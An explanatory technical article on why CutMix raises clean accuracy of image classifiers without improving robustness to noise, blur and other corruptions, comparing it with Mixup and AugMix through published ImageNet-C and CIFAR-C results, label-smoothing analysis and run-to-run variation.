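# Why some image mixing methods improve clean accuracy but not corruption robustness

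## Image mixing and the scoring of corruption robustness

Image mixing trains image classifiers, neural networks that assign each picture to a class such as "cat" or "bicycle", on blends of pictures. Its two best-known forms, Mixup and CutMix, combine two training pictures and their labels, and both usually raise accuracy on ordinary test photographs. On pictures with noise, blur, fog or poor lighting, a ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer convolutional network, gains almost nothing or even loses accuracy with CutMix, gains moderately and unevenly with Mixup, and usually gains more with AugMix, which blends altered copies of a single picture. Most of the direct evidence dates from 2019 to 2021, but the methods remain in everyday use. *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025) lists Mixup and CutMix among the methods used to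 train the best ready-trained classifiers in PyTorch, a standard software library for neural networks.

### Blending pictures and labels

Mixing is a form of data augmentation, which enlarges a training set with altered versions of its pictures. The classic alterations are mirroring, cropping, slight rotation and mild rescaling. Each altered picture keeps its original label, on the assumption that the alteration doesn't change the class. For example, a mirrored picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat.

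Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, gave up that assumption. Mixup takes two training pictures a and b at random, usually of different classes, and averages them pixel by pixel:

x = λa + (1 − λ)b

The labels are mixed by the same rule. An ordinary label assigns 1 to the true class and 0 to every other class. If λ is 0.7 and the pictures show a cat and a dog, the new label assigns 0.7 to cat and 0.3 to dog, and the training loss is lowest when the network's output matches those proportions.

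The weight λ is drawn from a Beta(α, α) distribution, which is symmetric on the range from 0 to 1. At α = 1, every weight is equally likely. Below 1, the weights concentrate near 0 and 1, so most blends are nearly one picture with a faint trace of another, and as α approaches 0, Mixup approaches ordinary training. On ImageNet, the standard collection of about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, Zhang and colleagues found gains for α between 0.1 and 0.4, while large values led to underfitting. The gain was also larger with longer training. With α = 0.2, Mixup lowered a ResNet-50's error only from 23.5% to 23.3% after 90 passes through the data, but from 23.6% to 22.1% after 200. Two papers that both use Mixup can therefore be training their models rather differently.

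CutMix grew out of a simpler method, Cutout. DeVries and Taylor (2017), in *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*, set a fixed-size square at a random place in each training picture to zero and left the label as it was. They wanted networks to cope with partly hidden objects, and to use the whole picture instead of a few telling details. Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, objected that blank pixels waste training data, and filled the hole with the matching region of a second picture:

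x = M·a + (1 − M)·b

Here M is a mask, a grid the size of the picture with 0 inside a rectangle and 1 everywhere else, and the multiplication is done pixel by pixel. The label is again λ of the first class and 1 − λ of the second, but λ is now the share of the area that picture a keeps. Yun and colleagues drew λ uniformly between 0 and 1, then set the rectangle's width and height to √(1 − λ) times those of the picture. For a 224 by 224 pixel picture and λ = 0.75, the patch is 112 by 112 pixels, a quarter of the area.

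Most of CutMix's gain on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, depends on weighting the label by area. CutMix reduced the error of a large network from 16.45% to 14.47%, but when Yun and colleagues gave the whole label to whichever picture filled more of the frame, the error was 15.89%.

This invented example compares the methods on greyscale pictures of four pixels, each with a value from 0 (black) to 255 (white). CutMix and Cutout both replace the bottom right pixel.

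| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture a | 200 | 180 | 40 | 60 | cat 1 |
| Picture b | 100 | 20 | 120 | 220 | dog 1 |
| Mixup, λ = 0.7 | 170 | 132 | 64 | 108 | cat 0.7, dog 0.3 |
| CutMix, λ = 0.75 | 200 | 180 | 40 | 220 | cat 0.75, dog 0.25 |
| Cutout | 200 | 180 | 40 | 0 | cat 1 |

The top left Mixup pixel, for instance, is 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 100 = 170. Mixup changes every pixel a little, whereas CutMix replaces one pixel and leaves the other three unchanged. Along the bottom row, brightness rises from left to right by 20 in the cat picture, 44 in the Mixup blend and 180 in the CutMix picture. The jump of 180 occurs at the border of the pasted patch, and every pasted rectangle can create a similar jump along each of its sides.

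*AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) averages several altered copies of one picture, usually with an added penalty when the network's predictions for the copies disagree. Every copy shows the same object, so the mixed picture keeps its original label. This trains the network to recognize an altered cat as a cat, while Mixup and CutMix train it to estimate the proportions of cat and dog in a composite. Mixing classes seems to matter for clean accuracy, since Zhang and colleagues found that blending only pictures with the same label did not bring Mixup's gains.

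### The corrupted test sets

Clean error is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier gets wrong, and clean accuracy is the share it gets right. For ImageNet, researchers usually measure both on 50,000 validation images kept out of training.

Corruption robustness is how well a classifier keeps its accuracy on pictures with kinds of alteration it did not train on, such as noise, blur, weather effects or digital processing. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, defined it as the probability of a correct answer, P(f(c(x)) = y), averaged over a set of corruptions c, where f is the classifier, x the original picture and y its true class. The averaging distinguishes corruption robustness from adversarial robustness, which concerns the worst small change an attacker could devise against one particular network.

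To measure it they built ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation pictures. They fall into four groups:

- Noise: Gaussian noise, as in low light; shot noise, from the discrete nature of light; and impulse noise, scattered wrong pixels of the kind that bit errors cause.
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- Digital: changed contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

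Group averages do not always cover the same corruptions, because some authors group them differently. For example, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) count brightness as a digital corruption in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*. Each corruption has five severity levels, from barely visible to severe, so every validation image has 75 altered versions. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on any of these corruptions, because testing a network on a corruption it was trained on does not measure how it handles unfamiliar ones.

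CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same 15 corruptions to the 10,000 test images in each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are 32 by 32 pixels. They are popular because they take little compute to run. Both also come with four extra corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation), for a total of 19, and papers differ on whether to include them. Siedel and colleagues average over all 19 in their own comparisons and over the original 15 when comparing with published results.

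Progress on a fixed list of corruptions can be misleading, because an augmentation may happen to resemble some of them. To guard against this, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) built a second test set in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. They wrote 30 new corruptions and measured how each one shifts the internal features of a network trained with only default augmentation. The ten whose shifts were farthest from those of ImageNet-C became ImageNet-C-bar (written with a bar over the C). It includes checkerboard patterns, sparkles, concentric waves and several unusual kinds of noise, again at five severities. They matched its overall difficulty to that of ImageNet-C, and a ResNet-50 with default augmentation gets 57.7% of images wrong on ImageNet-C-bar and 58.1% on ImageNet-C. They also made a CIFAR-10 version with a partly different set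 of ten corruptions.

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) show in *LAION-C* that training sets gathered from the web already contain noisy, blurred and heavily compressed pictures, so most ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer unfamiliar to models trained on this data. This is less of a problem for the mixing experiments, which usually test a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet alone.

### Corruption error and its pitfalls

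Some corruptions are harder than others; fog hides an object more than a change in brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a model's error on each corruption by the error of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. The result is the corruption error, or CE:

CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

E₁ to E₅ are the model's error rates at the five severities, and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 CEs. Papers report CE and mCE as percentages, and lower is better.

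Suppose a model gets 40%, 48%, 58%, 70% and 84% of the foggy pictures wrong as the fog thickens, and AlexNet gets 65%, 72%, 80%, 88% and 95% wrong. The sums are 300 and 400, so the model's CE for fog is 75%, although its average error in fog is 60%. Dividing by AlexNet's error also means that the same improvement lowers the CE more on corruptions where AlexNet makes fewer errors. AlexNet's average error in this fog is 80%, so a five-point drop in the model's average error lowers its CE by 6.25 points. On a milder corruption where AlexNet's average error was 50%, the same drop would lower the CE by 10 points.

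AlexNet has an mCE of 100 by construction. Hendrycks and Dietterich measured 76.7 for a standard ResNet-50, with CEs ranging from 57 for brightness to 89 for frosted glass blur.

A classifier can lower its mCE just by becoming more accurate in general, so Hendrycks and Dietterich also report a relative CE, which subtracts the clean error from each error rate before dividing. If the clean error is 24% for the model in the fog example and 44% for AlexNet, fog adds 36 points to the average error of each, and the relative CE is 100%. The model's error in fog is lower than AlexNet's only because its clean error is lower. The measured result for the ResNet-50 is similar, with a relative mCE of 105.0, and Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that greater clean accuracy explains most of the progress in mCE from AlexNet to ResNet. This pattern makes CutMix's record odd. If it held for augmentations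 as it did for architectures, a method that lowers the clean error by two points should also lower the mCE.

The same performance can be reported as quite different numbers. On CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, most papers, including that of Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, give the plain average error, but on ImageNet-C they divide by AlexNet's error. Mintun and colleagues use plain error on ImageNet too, so their baseline ResNet-50 scores 58.1 rather than somewhere in the seventies. Siedel and colleagues report accuracy instead, so their 93.54% on CIFAR-10-C is an error of 6.46%.

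Image preparation also varies. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports both plain average error and mCE, and notes that researchers have used slightly different pipelines for ImageNet-C. The published files are lightly compressed JPEGs, whereas Mintun and colleagues corrupt the images in memory and warn that this difference can affect results, especially for fine-grained corruptions. Comparing results within one paper is therefore safer than comparing them across papers.

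Researchers still use both ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C-bar. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports mCEs of 76.7 and 79.4, respectively, for a plain ResNet-50, 71.7 and 71.4 with Mixup, and 72.8 and 74.8 with AugMix. Mixup has the lower error on both sets, although AugMix usually does better.

### Coarse and fine detail

One explanation for why some mixing methods improve accuracy on clean images but not on corrupted ones involves spatial frequency, the rate at which brightness or colour changes across an image. Low spatial frequencies are broad changes, such as a sky that pales towards the horizon or the dark mass of a dog on a lawn. High spatial frequencies are fine changes, such as fur, blades of grass, film grain and sharp outlines. Squinting removes most of the high frequencies and keeps the low ones. One optical illusion combines the fine detail of Albert Einstein's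 face with the coarse shading of Marilyn Monroe's, so viewers see Einstein up close and Monroe from across the room.

A row of pixels with values 100, 110, 120, 130 changes slowly and is mostly low frequency. A row with values 100, 180, 100, 180 alternates at every pixel, which is the highest frequency a row can hold. The Fourier transform splits any image into a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and gives the strength of each.

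Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* that "high" and "low" frequency are relative terms, because photographs have most of their energy in the low frequencies. Gaussian noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, so it is a high-frequency corruption relative to a photograph. Many kinds of blur also count as high-frequency corruptions because they remove or alter fine detail. Fog and contrast changes act mainly on the low frequencies. A patch border in a CutMix image is an abrupt step, which can only be reproduced by a sum of waves that includes high frequencies.

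### What the CutMix paper tested

Yun and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet for 300 epochs and reported the best result each method reached during training. CutMix reduced the clean error from 23.68% to 21.40%, a strong result for a method that adds almost no computation. A ResNet-152, which has more than twice as many parameters, had an error of 21.69%. Cutout reached 22.93%, and Mixup reached 22.58% with α set to 1, well above the range in which Zhang and colleagues had found gains.

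The abstract also says that CutMix improves robustness against "input corruptions", but the paper's robustness experiments did not test the noise, blur and fog that this phrase suggests to readers who know ImageNet-C. One experiment used an adversarial attack, the fast gradient sign method, which uses full knowledge of the network to nudge every pixel in the direction that raises the network's loss. Accuracy under attack was 8.2% for the plain ResNet-50, 11.5% with Cutout, 24.4% with Mixup and 31.0% with CutMix.

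For the occlusion test, Yun and colleagues blanked out either a square in the centre of each picture or everything outside it, and varied the size of the square. Cutout and CutMix lowered the error substantially, and Mixup lowered it only marginally. Yun and colleagues also blended pairs of validation pictures and counted how often a network predicted a class that belonged to neither. Networks trained with Mixup and CutMix made that mistake less often than the plain network, while Cutout made almost no difference.

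The occlusion and blending tests resemble CutMix training, in which a pasted rectangle hides part of one object and puts two classes in the same image. The adversarial attack resembles it less, but it measures performance under a worst-case change tailored to one network, whereas corruption robustness is an average over changes chosen independently of the network. None of these experiments tested a CutMix network on the noise, blur, weather or compression of ImageNet-C.

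## The 2019 test of Mixup and CutMix on corrupted ImageNet images

Chun, Oh and colleagues (2019), the six researchers who introduced CutMix, measured how well networks trained with Cutout, Mixup and CutMix classify the corrupted pictures of ImageNet-C. They presented the study, *An Empirical Evaluation on Robustness and Uncertainty of Regularization Methods*, at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2019 and posted it online in 2020. They mainly wanted to know whether regularization methods that need little computation could rival methods designed for robustness that need much more. Regularization keeps a network from fitting its training pictures too closely. Their tables also compare Mixup and CutMix directly, on clean and corrupted pictures.

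### Training and testing

For ImageNet, Chun and colleagues trained ResNet-50s with the scheme from the CutMix paper, including its 300 passes through the data and α = 1 for both Mixup and CutMix. They used batches of 256 images and cut the learning rate to a tenth after passes 75, 150 and 225. Cutout blanked a square of 112 by 112 pixels. For CIFAR-100, they used PyramidNet-200, a deep convolutional network with about as many parameters as a ResNet-50. All the networks compared below also used random cropping and mirroring as basic augmentation.

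The plain, Cutout and Mixup networks have the same clean ImageNet errors, to two decimal places, as those of Yun and colleagues, so they are probably the same trained networks. The CutMix error differs slightly, at 21.60% instead of 21.40%.

### Results on ImageNet-C

The table gives each network's clean error, its results on the four groups of corruptions, and its mCE. Lower is better in every column.

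| Training | Clean error | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23.68 | 78.58 | 86.63 | 64.99 | 80.24 | 77.55 |
| Cutout | 22.93 | 79.94 | 85.37 | 65.34 | 81.87 | 78.01 |
| Mixup | 22.58 | 73.09 | 81.49 | 58.83 | 74.42 | 71.88 |
| CutMix | 21.60 | 80.88 | 84.87 | 64.11 | 83.95 | 78.29 |

CutMix has the lowest clean error in the table and the highest mCE. Compared with plain training, it lowered the clean error by 2.08 points but raised the mCE by 0.74. Mixup lowered the clean error by only 1.10 points, but it also lowered the mCE by 5.67.

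Mixup improved all four groups by similar amounts, between 5.1 and 6.2 points. CutMix lost 2.30 points on noise and 3.71 on digital corruptions, and gained 1.76 on blur and 0.88 on weather. In the mCE, the loss on noise and the gain on blur cancel almost exactly, so the net rise comes from the digital group. Chun and colleagues give only group averages, so it is unclear which of the four digital corruptions caused that group's loss.

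Cutout's results are similar, with small losses on noise and digital corruptions and a small gain on blur. Like CutMix, it hides part of the picture with a rectangle that usually has sharp borders, but it doesn't use a second picture or change the label.

Chun and colleagues said little about CutMix's loss on corrupted pictures. They concluded that Mixup helps against common corruptions, and that CutMix does better on clean, adversarially attacked and partly hidden pictures. CutMix had a lower average error than plain training, 62.08 against 67.43, despite a net loss on the four corruption groups. The average gives equal weight to seven results: the clean error, the error under attack, the error on pictures with a black square in the centre, and the errors on the four corruption groups. CutMix lowered the error under attack by 22.81 points and the error on the partly hidden pictures by 15.92,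 which outweighed its loss on the corruption groups.

### What the group figures measure

In the caption of their ImageNet table, Chun and colleagues describe the results as top-1 errors, meaning the percentage of pictures for which the network's first choice is wrong. For the four corruption groups this cannot be right. The groups contain 3, 4, 4 and 4 corruptions, and averaging the group figures with those weights gives the mCE. For CutMix:

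(3 × 80.88 + 4 × 84.87 + 4 × 64.11 + 4 × 83.95) / 15 = 78.29

The same calculation reproduces the mCE in all twelve rows of their table. Averaging plain error rates would give another plain error rate rather than an mCE, so the group figures must already be relative to AlexNet. The CutMix network's 80.88 for noise therefore means that it made about 81% as many errors as AlexNet on noisy images, not that it misclassified 81% of them.

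*On Mixup Regularization* (Carratino, Cissé and colleagues, 2020) reports both mCE and plain average error for ResNet-50s trained with Mixup, which allows a rough conversion between the two. In one setting, an mCE of 67.95 corresponded to an average error of 53.4%. At that ratio, the networks in the 2019 test got about 61% of the corrupted pictures wrong with plain training, 56% with Mixup and 61.5% with CutMix. Corruption therefore added roughly 37 points to the error with plain training, 34 with Mixup and 40 with CutMix. CutMix had an error two points lower than plain training on clean pictures, but it had no advantage on corrupted ones.

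### A wider split on CIFAR-100

On CIFAR-100-C, Chun and colleagues report plain error rates, so no conversion is necessary.

| Training | Clean error | Error on CIFAR-100-C | Added by corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 16.45 | 45.11 | 28.66 |
| Cutout | 16.53 | 51.65 | 35.12 |
| Mixup | 15.63 | 42.81 | 27.18 |
| CutMix | 14.23 | 49.83 | 35.60 |

CutMix again has the lowest clean error, but its error on corrupted images is 4.72 points higher than with plain training. Corruption raises the error of the CutMix and Cutout networks by almost the same amount, about 35 points, so CutMix has a lower error than Cutout on corrupted images only because its clean error is lower.

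Chun and colleagues also break the CIFAR result down by corruption group for Cutout, but not for CutMix. With Cutout, the error on noisy pictures rose from 74.62% to 89.77%, while the error on the other three groups rose by only 3.6 to 4.6 points. On ImageNet, Cutout's losses on noise and digital corruptions were both small.

Training on pictures with added Gaussian noise, which is one of the test corruptions, lowered the error on CIFAR-100-C to 42.01% but raised the clean error to 19.49%. Mixup came within a percentage point of that CIFAR-100-C error without training on noise, and it also lowered the clean error.

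### Variation between training runs

Chun and colleagues give one number per method, with no error bars, and do not say how many networks they trained for each. This matters because networks trained identically except for the random seed, which sets their starting weights among other things, end up with slightly different errors.

Networks that differ only in their random seed often vary much more in accuracy on corrupted images than on clean ones. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes 50 such ResNet-50s. Their clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. At the highest corruption severity, the standard deviation was 0.3 points for brightness, 0.8 for contrast and 2.4 for pixelation. A network's clean accuracy was also a poor predictor of its accuracy on corrupted images.

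Pixelation is one of the four digital corruptions, the group where CutMix lost most. As a rough estimate, if accuracy on pixelated pictures varied by 2.4 points between seeds at every severity and AlexNet got about 70% of them wrong, the CE for pixelation would vary by 3.4 points and the group's average by about 0.9. Two networks would then typically differ by about 1.2 points on that average. CutMix lost 3.71 points, three times as much, so an unlucky seed on pixelation alone is unlikely to explain the loss.

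CutMix's 0.74-point rise in mCE is less certain. Carratino and colleagues trained their Mixup networks ten times and report standard errors of 0.14 and 0.22 for the mCE in two settings. Those are uncertainties of the average, and single runs vary about three times as much, with a standard deviation of 0.4 to 0.7 points. Two single runs of the same method would therefore often differ by 0.6 to 1.0 points, so CutMix's rise could easily be due to chance.

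These figures may actually be standard deviations, because the matching figures for clean accuracy, 0.09 and 0.21 points, are close to the spread among the 50 networks with different seeds. If so, two runs would typically differ by only 0.2 to 0.3 points, and a difference of 0.74 points would be more than chance usually produces. Mixup's gain of 5.67 points is far too large to be chance either way.

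Comparisons with other papers do not settle the question. The plain ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and Dietterich tested had an mCE of 76.7, which is 0.85 lower than that of the plain network of Chun and colleagues. This gap is larger than the one between plain training and CutMix. Individual corruption groups differ even more, with the four blur CEs averaging 80.5 for Hendrycks and Dietterich's network and 86.63 in the 2019 test. Differences in training or image preparation could explain this, and they would affect all the networks within one study alike.

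The ImageNet result does show that a large gain in clean accuracy brought no gain in mCE. The evidence that CutMix harms corruption robustness is stronger on CIFAR-100. In *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing*, Siedel, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained a smaller network five times on CIFAR-100, and its accuracy on corrupted images had a standard deviation of 0.6 points. CutMix's loss of 4.72 points is several times larger than such variation would produce.

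Mixup's gain also holds in repeated runs. In *RegMixup*, Pinto, Yang and colleagues (2022) averaged results over five seeds and found that Mixup raised accuracy on CIFAR-100-C from 52.54% to 56.99% with a WideResNet and from 50.62% to 53.96% with a ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10-C, the gains were 5.08 and 3.45 points, respectively.

### Softened labels as an explanation

Mixup and CutMix change the labels as well as the images, so Mixup's gain might come partly from the labels. Label smoothing makes it possible to study that part separately because it leaves the images unchanged. It takes a small share of each label, usually 0.1, from the true class and spreads it equally over all classes, including the true one. With 1,000 classes, the true class gets 0.9001 and each of the others gets 0.0001. This discourages extremely confident predictions.

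Chun and colleagues trained each kind of ImageNet network with and without label smoothing.

| Training | Clean error | Clean error with smoothing | mCE | mCE with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23.68 | 22.31 | 77.55 | 74.44 |
| Cutout | 22.93 | 22.02 | 78.01 | 76.54 |
| Mixup | 22.58 | 22.41 | 71.88 | 69.14 |
| CutMix | 21.60 | 21.87 | 78.29 | 76.55 |

Smoothing alone lowered the mCE by 3.11 points, more than half of Mixup's gain, although the training images were the same kind as in plain training. Mixup with smoothing reached an mCE of 69.14. Chun and colleagues note that this was slightly better than the best published result at the time, 69.3, from a method whose training images take a lot of work to prepare.

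Mixup already contains some label smoothing, and Carratino and colleagues worked out how much. In any blend, one picture has a weight of at least one half. Call the average of this larger weight θ. Averaged over all the partners that a picture could have, the label of a blend it dominates is

θy + (1 − θ)ȳ

where y is the picture's own label and ȳ is the average label of the training set. When all classes are equally common, this is label smoothing with a share of 1 − θ. For α = 1, the larger weight is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, so θ is 0.75 and the share is 0.25. For α = 0.2, the value that Zhang and colleagues used on ImageNet, the share is about 0.10, the same as in ordinary label smoothing.

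The formula for the average label also applies to CutMix, which mixes labels by the same rule and draws λ from the same distribution. With α = 1, both methods soften labels by about a quarter on average, but their mCEs differ by 6.41 points. Softened labels therefore cannot explain why Mixup beats CutMix, though they may help explain why it beats plain training. The difference between the two methods must come from the images, or from how the images and labels interact.

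CutMix also looks worse when compared with a plain network trained on smoothed labels, which is arguably the fairer comparison because CutMix softens labels too. The CutMix network's clean error is 0.71 points lower, but its mCE is 3.85 points higher, and the mCE gap is still 2.11 points when label smoothing is added to CutMix. If softened labels bring CutMix any of the benefit they bring to plain training, its mixed images must raise mCE by more than the observed 0.74 points.

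On ImageNet, adding label smoothing to the Mixup network lowered its mCE by 2.74 points, almost as much as it did for the plain network. This also gives some reason to doubt that softened labels account for most of Mixup's gain. If they did, further smoothing should add little, unless stronger smoothing keeps helping. However, the effects on different types of corruption changed when smoothing was combined with Mixup. On its own, smoothing helped most on blur, by 4.33 points, and least on noise, by 1.50. Added to Mixup, it improved noise by 7.73 points and made blur worse by 1.46. Without repeated runs, it is hard to know whether this reflects a real interaction between the two methods or is partly chance.

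On CIFAR-100, label smoothing lowered the error on corrupted pictures from 51.65% to 48.74% with Cutout and from 42.81% to 42.20% with Mixup, but raised it from 49.83% to 51.01% with CutMix. Label smoothing also raised the plain network's clean error from 16.45% to 16.73% and its error on corrupted pictures from 45.11% to 46.50%. Mixup lowered both errors compared with plain training, so softened labels alone are unlikely to explain its gain on this dataset.

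Later experiments also found no reliable benefit from smoothing. Siedel and colleagues added it to TrivialAugment, which applies one randomly chosen alteration, such as a rotation or contrast change, to each training image. Accuracy on corrupted images fell from 87.12% to 86.91% on CIFAR-10, but rose from 62.55% to 63.31% on CIFAR-100 and from 31.02% to 32.56% on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Neither increase exceeded the combined standard deviations over five runs.

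Accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-100 pictures fell to 60.01% when Siedel and colleagues softened labels more heavily as alterations grew stronger, down to the level of random guessing for the strongest. They also tested random cropping with labels softened according to the crop. Compared with ordinary random cropping on CIFAR-100, this raised clean accuracy from 76.58% to 78.01% but lowered accuracy on corrupted pictures from 46.10% to 43.49%. CutMix shows the same split between clean and corrupted accuracy, even though this cropping method never combines two pictures.

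A more direct test would blend the pictures, keep ordinary labels and measure the result on ImageNet-C. *On Mixup Training* (2019) describes an experiment that took the first two steps, giving each blended picture the full label of whichever class had the larger weight. The experiment measured calibration, which is how closely a network's confidence matches its accuracy. Blending the pictures alone did not bring the improvement in calibration that full Mixup did.

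Carratino and colleagues offer a reason why Mixup's blended pictures and softened labels might depend on each other. They show mathematically that blending acts like a penalty on changes in the network's output as its input changes, and pushes the network towards behaving like a linear model. The penalty fades once the network's predicted probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Softened labels keep the penalty active by preventing such extreme predictions. If the same penalty protects against noise and blur, which they did not test, neither blended pictures nor softened labels would produce Mixup's full gain alone. Their derivation treats the second picture as a small disturbance of the first, which describes a faint Mixup blend reasonably well but a CutMix picture poorly, because CutMix changes a whole block of pixels at once.

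## AugMix against Mixup and CutMix on CIFAR

In 2019, Hendrycks and colleagues compared AugMix, which blends altered copies of a single picture, with Mixup and CutMix on corrupted CIFAR images, using four networks. Error rates on clean images were nearly equal. On CIFAR-10-C, the AugMix networks made about half as many errors as the Mixup networks, and the CutMix networks made slightly more errors than plain networks.

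### How AugMix makes a training picture

AugMix uses nine operations. Five move the picture: rotation, horizontal and vertical shifts, and horizontal and vertical shears, which slant it. The other four change pixel values. Posterizing reduces the number of brightness levels, and solarizing inverts all pixels brighter than a threshold. Autocontrast stretches the brightness range to run from black to white, and equalizing spreads the pixels evenly over that range.

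For each training picture x, the algorithm takes three steps:

1. It makes three altered copies, x₁, x₂ and x₃. Each copy goes through its own random chain of one, two or three operations, each at a random strength.
2. It averages the copies with random weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that add up to 1. The weights come from a Dirichlet(1, 1, 1) distribution, which makes every such combination equally likely.
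3. It blends this average with the original picture, using a weight m from a Beta(1, 1) distribution, which makes every value between 0 and 1 equally likely.

The finished picture is

m·x + (1 − m)(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃)

Suppose a pixel has the value 200 in the original and 180, 140 and 220 in the three copies. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the copies average 176. If m, the original's weight in the blend, is 0.4, the final value is 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 176, or about 186. On average, the original makes up half of the blend and each copy a sixth.

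Long chains of image operations give more variety, but they can distort a picture until it no longer looks realistic. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore kept the chains short and got more variety by blending the outputs of several. Mixing in the original picture also keeps the result close to it.

The published AugMix takes its operations from AutoAugment, an earlier method that searches for the best set of alterations for a given dataset. It leaves out contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout, which overlap or might overlap with the ImageNet-C corruptions, and it uses no noise or blur. PyTorch's built-in AugMix adds contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness back by default. A network trained with those defaults has been trained on changes in brightness and contrast, two of the ImageNet-C corruptions, so its score is not comparable with the published ones.

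### The consistency loss

PyTorch's version only makes the pictures. The full method also changes the training loss. For each training picture, the network classifies the original and two separate AugMix versions of it. If its predictions are p₀, p₁ and p₂, the loss is

L(p₀, y) + c · JS(p₀, p₁, p₂)

L is the ordinary classification loss on the original picture with label y, and c is a fixed weight. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the three predictions are identical and grows as they move apart. To calculate it, take the average prediction M = (p₀ + p₁ + p₂)/3 and then

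JS = [KL(p₀, M) + KL(p₁, M) + KL(p₂, M)] / 3

KL(p, M), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one prediction lies from the average. It is the sum of p · ln(p/M) over all classes. Here is an invented example with two classes:

| Picture | Cat | Dog | KL from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.116 |
| First AugMix version | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.026 |
| Second AugMix version | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.192 |
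| Average | 0.7 | 0.3 | |

The JS divergence is 0.111, the mean of the three KL values. Most of it comes from the second AugMix version, which the network classifies as a dog. If the network assigned that version probabilities of 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog, the divergence would fall to 0.022.

Only the first part of the loss, the classification loss on the original image, uses the true label. If all three predictions were wrong but identical, the consistency penalty would be zero, but the classification loss would still be high. The divergence between three predictions cannot exceed ln 3, about 1.10, regardless of the number of classes, so one badly distorted image cannot dominate the training.

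Carratino and colleagues showed that Mixup acts indirectly like a penalty on changes in the network's output. AugMix applies such a penalty directly, and only for image changes that leave the object the same. Hendrycks and colleagues found that comparing the original with two altered versions worked better than comparing it with one, and that adding a third brought only a marginal gain.

AugMix's consistency penalty slows training. *Puzzle Mix* (2020) points out that it requires three times as many network evaluations as other mixing methods. *NoisyMix* (Erichson, Lim and colleagues, 2024) builds on AugMix and keeps the penalty. Siedel and colleagues timed NoisyMix at 38 seconds per pass through CIFAR-100, against 18 seconds for plain training.

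### Results on four networks

Hendrycks and colleagues trained four convolutional networks. They trained an All Convolutional Network and a Wide ResNet for 100 passes through the data, and a DenseNet and a ResNeXt for 200. They also used random mirroring and cropping for every network and kept the AugMix settings the same throughout. The table gives errors in percent, averaged over the four networks.

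| Training | Clean CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | Added by corruption | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5.4 | 29.0 | 23.6 | 55.6 |
| Mixup | 5.2 | 23.5 | 18.3 | 52.6 |
| CutMix | 5.0 | 30.3 | 25.3 | 55.5 |
| AugMix | 5.1 | 12.5 | 7.4 | 38.3 |

The clean errors are within 0.4 points of each other, so clean accuracy cannot explain the differences on corrupted images. Corruption raises error by 25.3 points for the CutMix networks but only 7.4 points for the AugMix networks.

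The ranking hardly depends on the network. AugMix had the lowest error for all four networks on both corrupted test sets, and Mixup was always better than CutMix. On CIFAR-10-C, CutMix was worse than plain training for every network, by 0.2 to 2.8 points. With the ResNeXt, for example, it lowered the clean error from 4.3% to 3.9% but raised the error on corrupted images from 27.5% to 29.5%. AugMix reduced the error for each of the 15 corruptions, so its average does not depend on a few large gains. A network trained with AugMix was also much less sensitive than a plainly trained one to added wave patterns of medium and high frequency.

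A second test set, CIFAR-10-P, measures stability instead of accuracy. It contains short sequences in which a picture changes slightly from frame to frame, for instance by getting brighter, and the score is how often the predicted class changes between frames. The average was 4.3% with plain training, 3.6% with Mixup, 5.2% with CutMix and 1.6% with AugMix. CutMix therefore made predictions less stable than plain training did, even under small changes.

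The comparison was not completely even. Hendrycks and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0001 for the Mixup networks and 0.0005 for all the others. Weight decay is a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. They followed earlier work on Mixup in using the weaker penalty, but the Mixup results therefore reflect this difference as well as Mixup itself. They also report a single error for each network and method, without a measure of variation between runs.

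### Repeat experiments

Erichson and colleagues repeated the comparison with five random seeds per method and the same basic training settings for every method. They used a Wide ResNet of a different size and reported accuracies, which are converted to errors in the table.

| Training | Clean CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | Clean CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.0 | 25.1 | 21.0 | 52.6 |
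| Mixup | 3.3 | 19.2 | 19.1 | 46.1 |
| CutMix | 3.3 | 28.4 | 19.7 | 51.5 |
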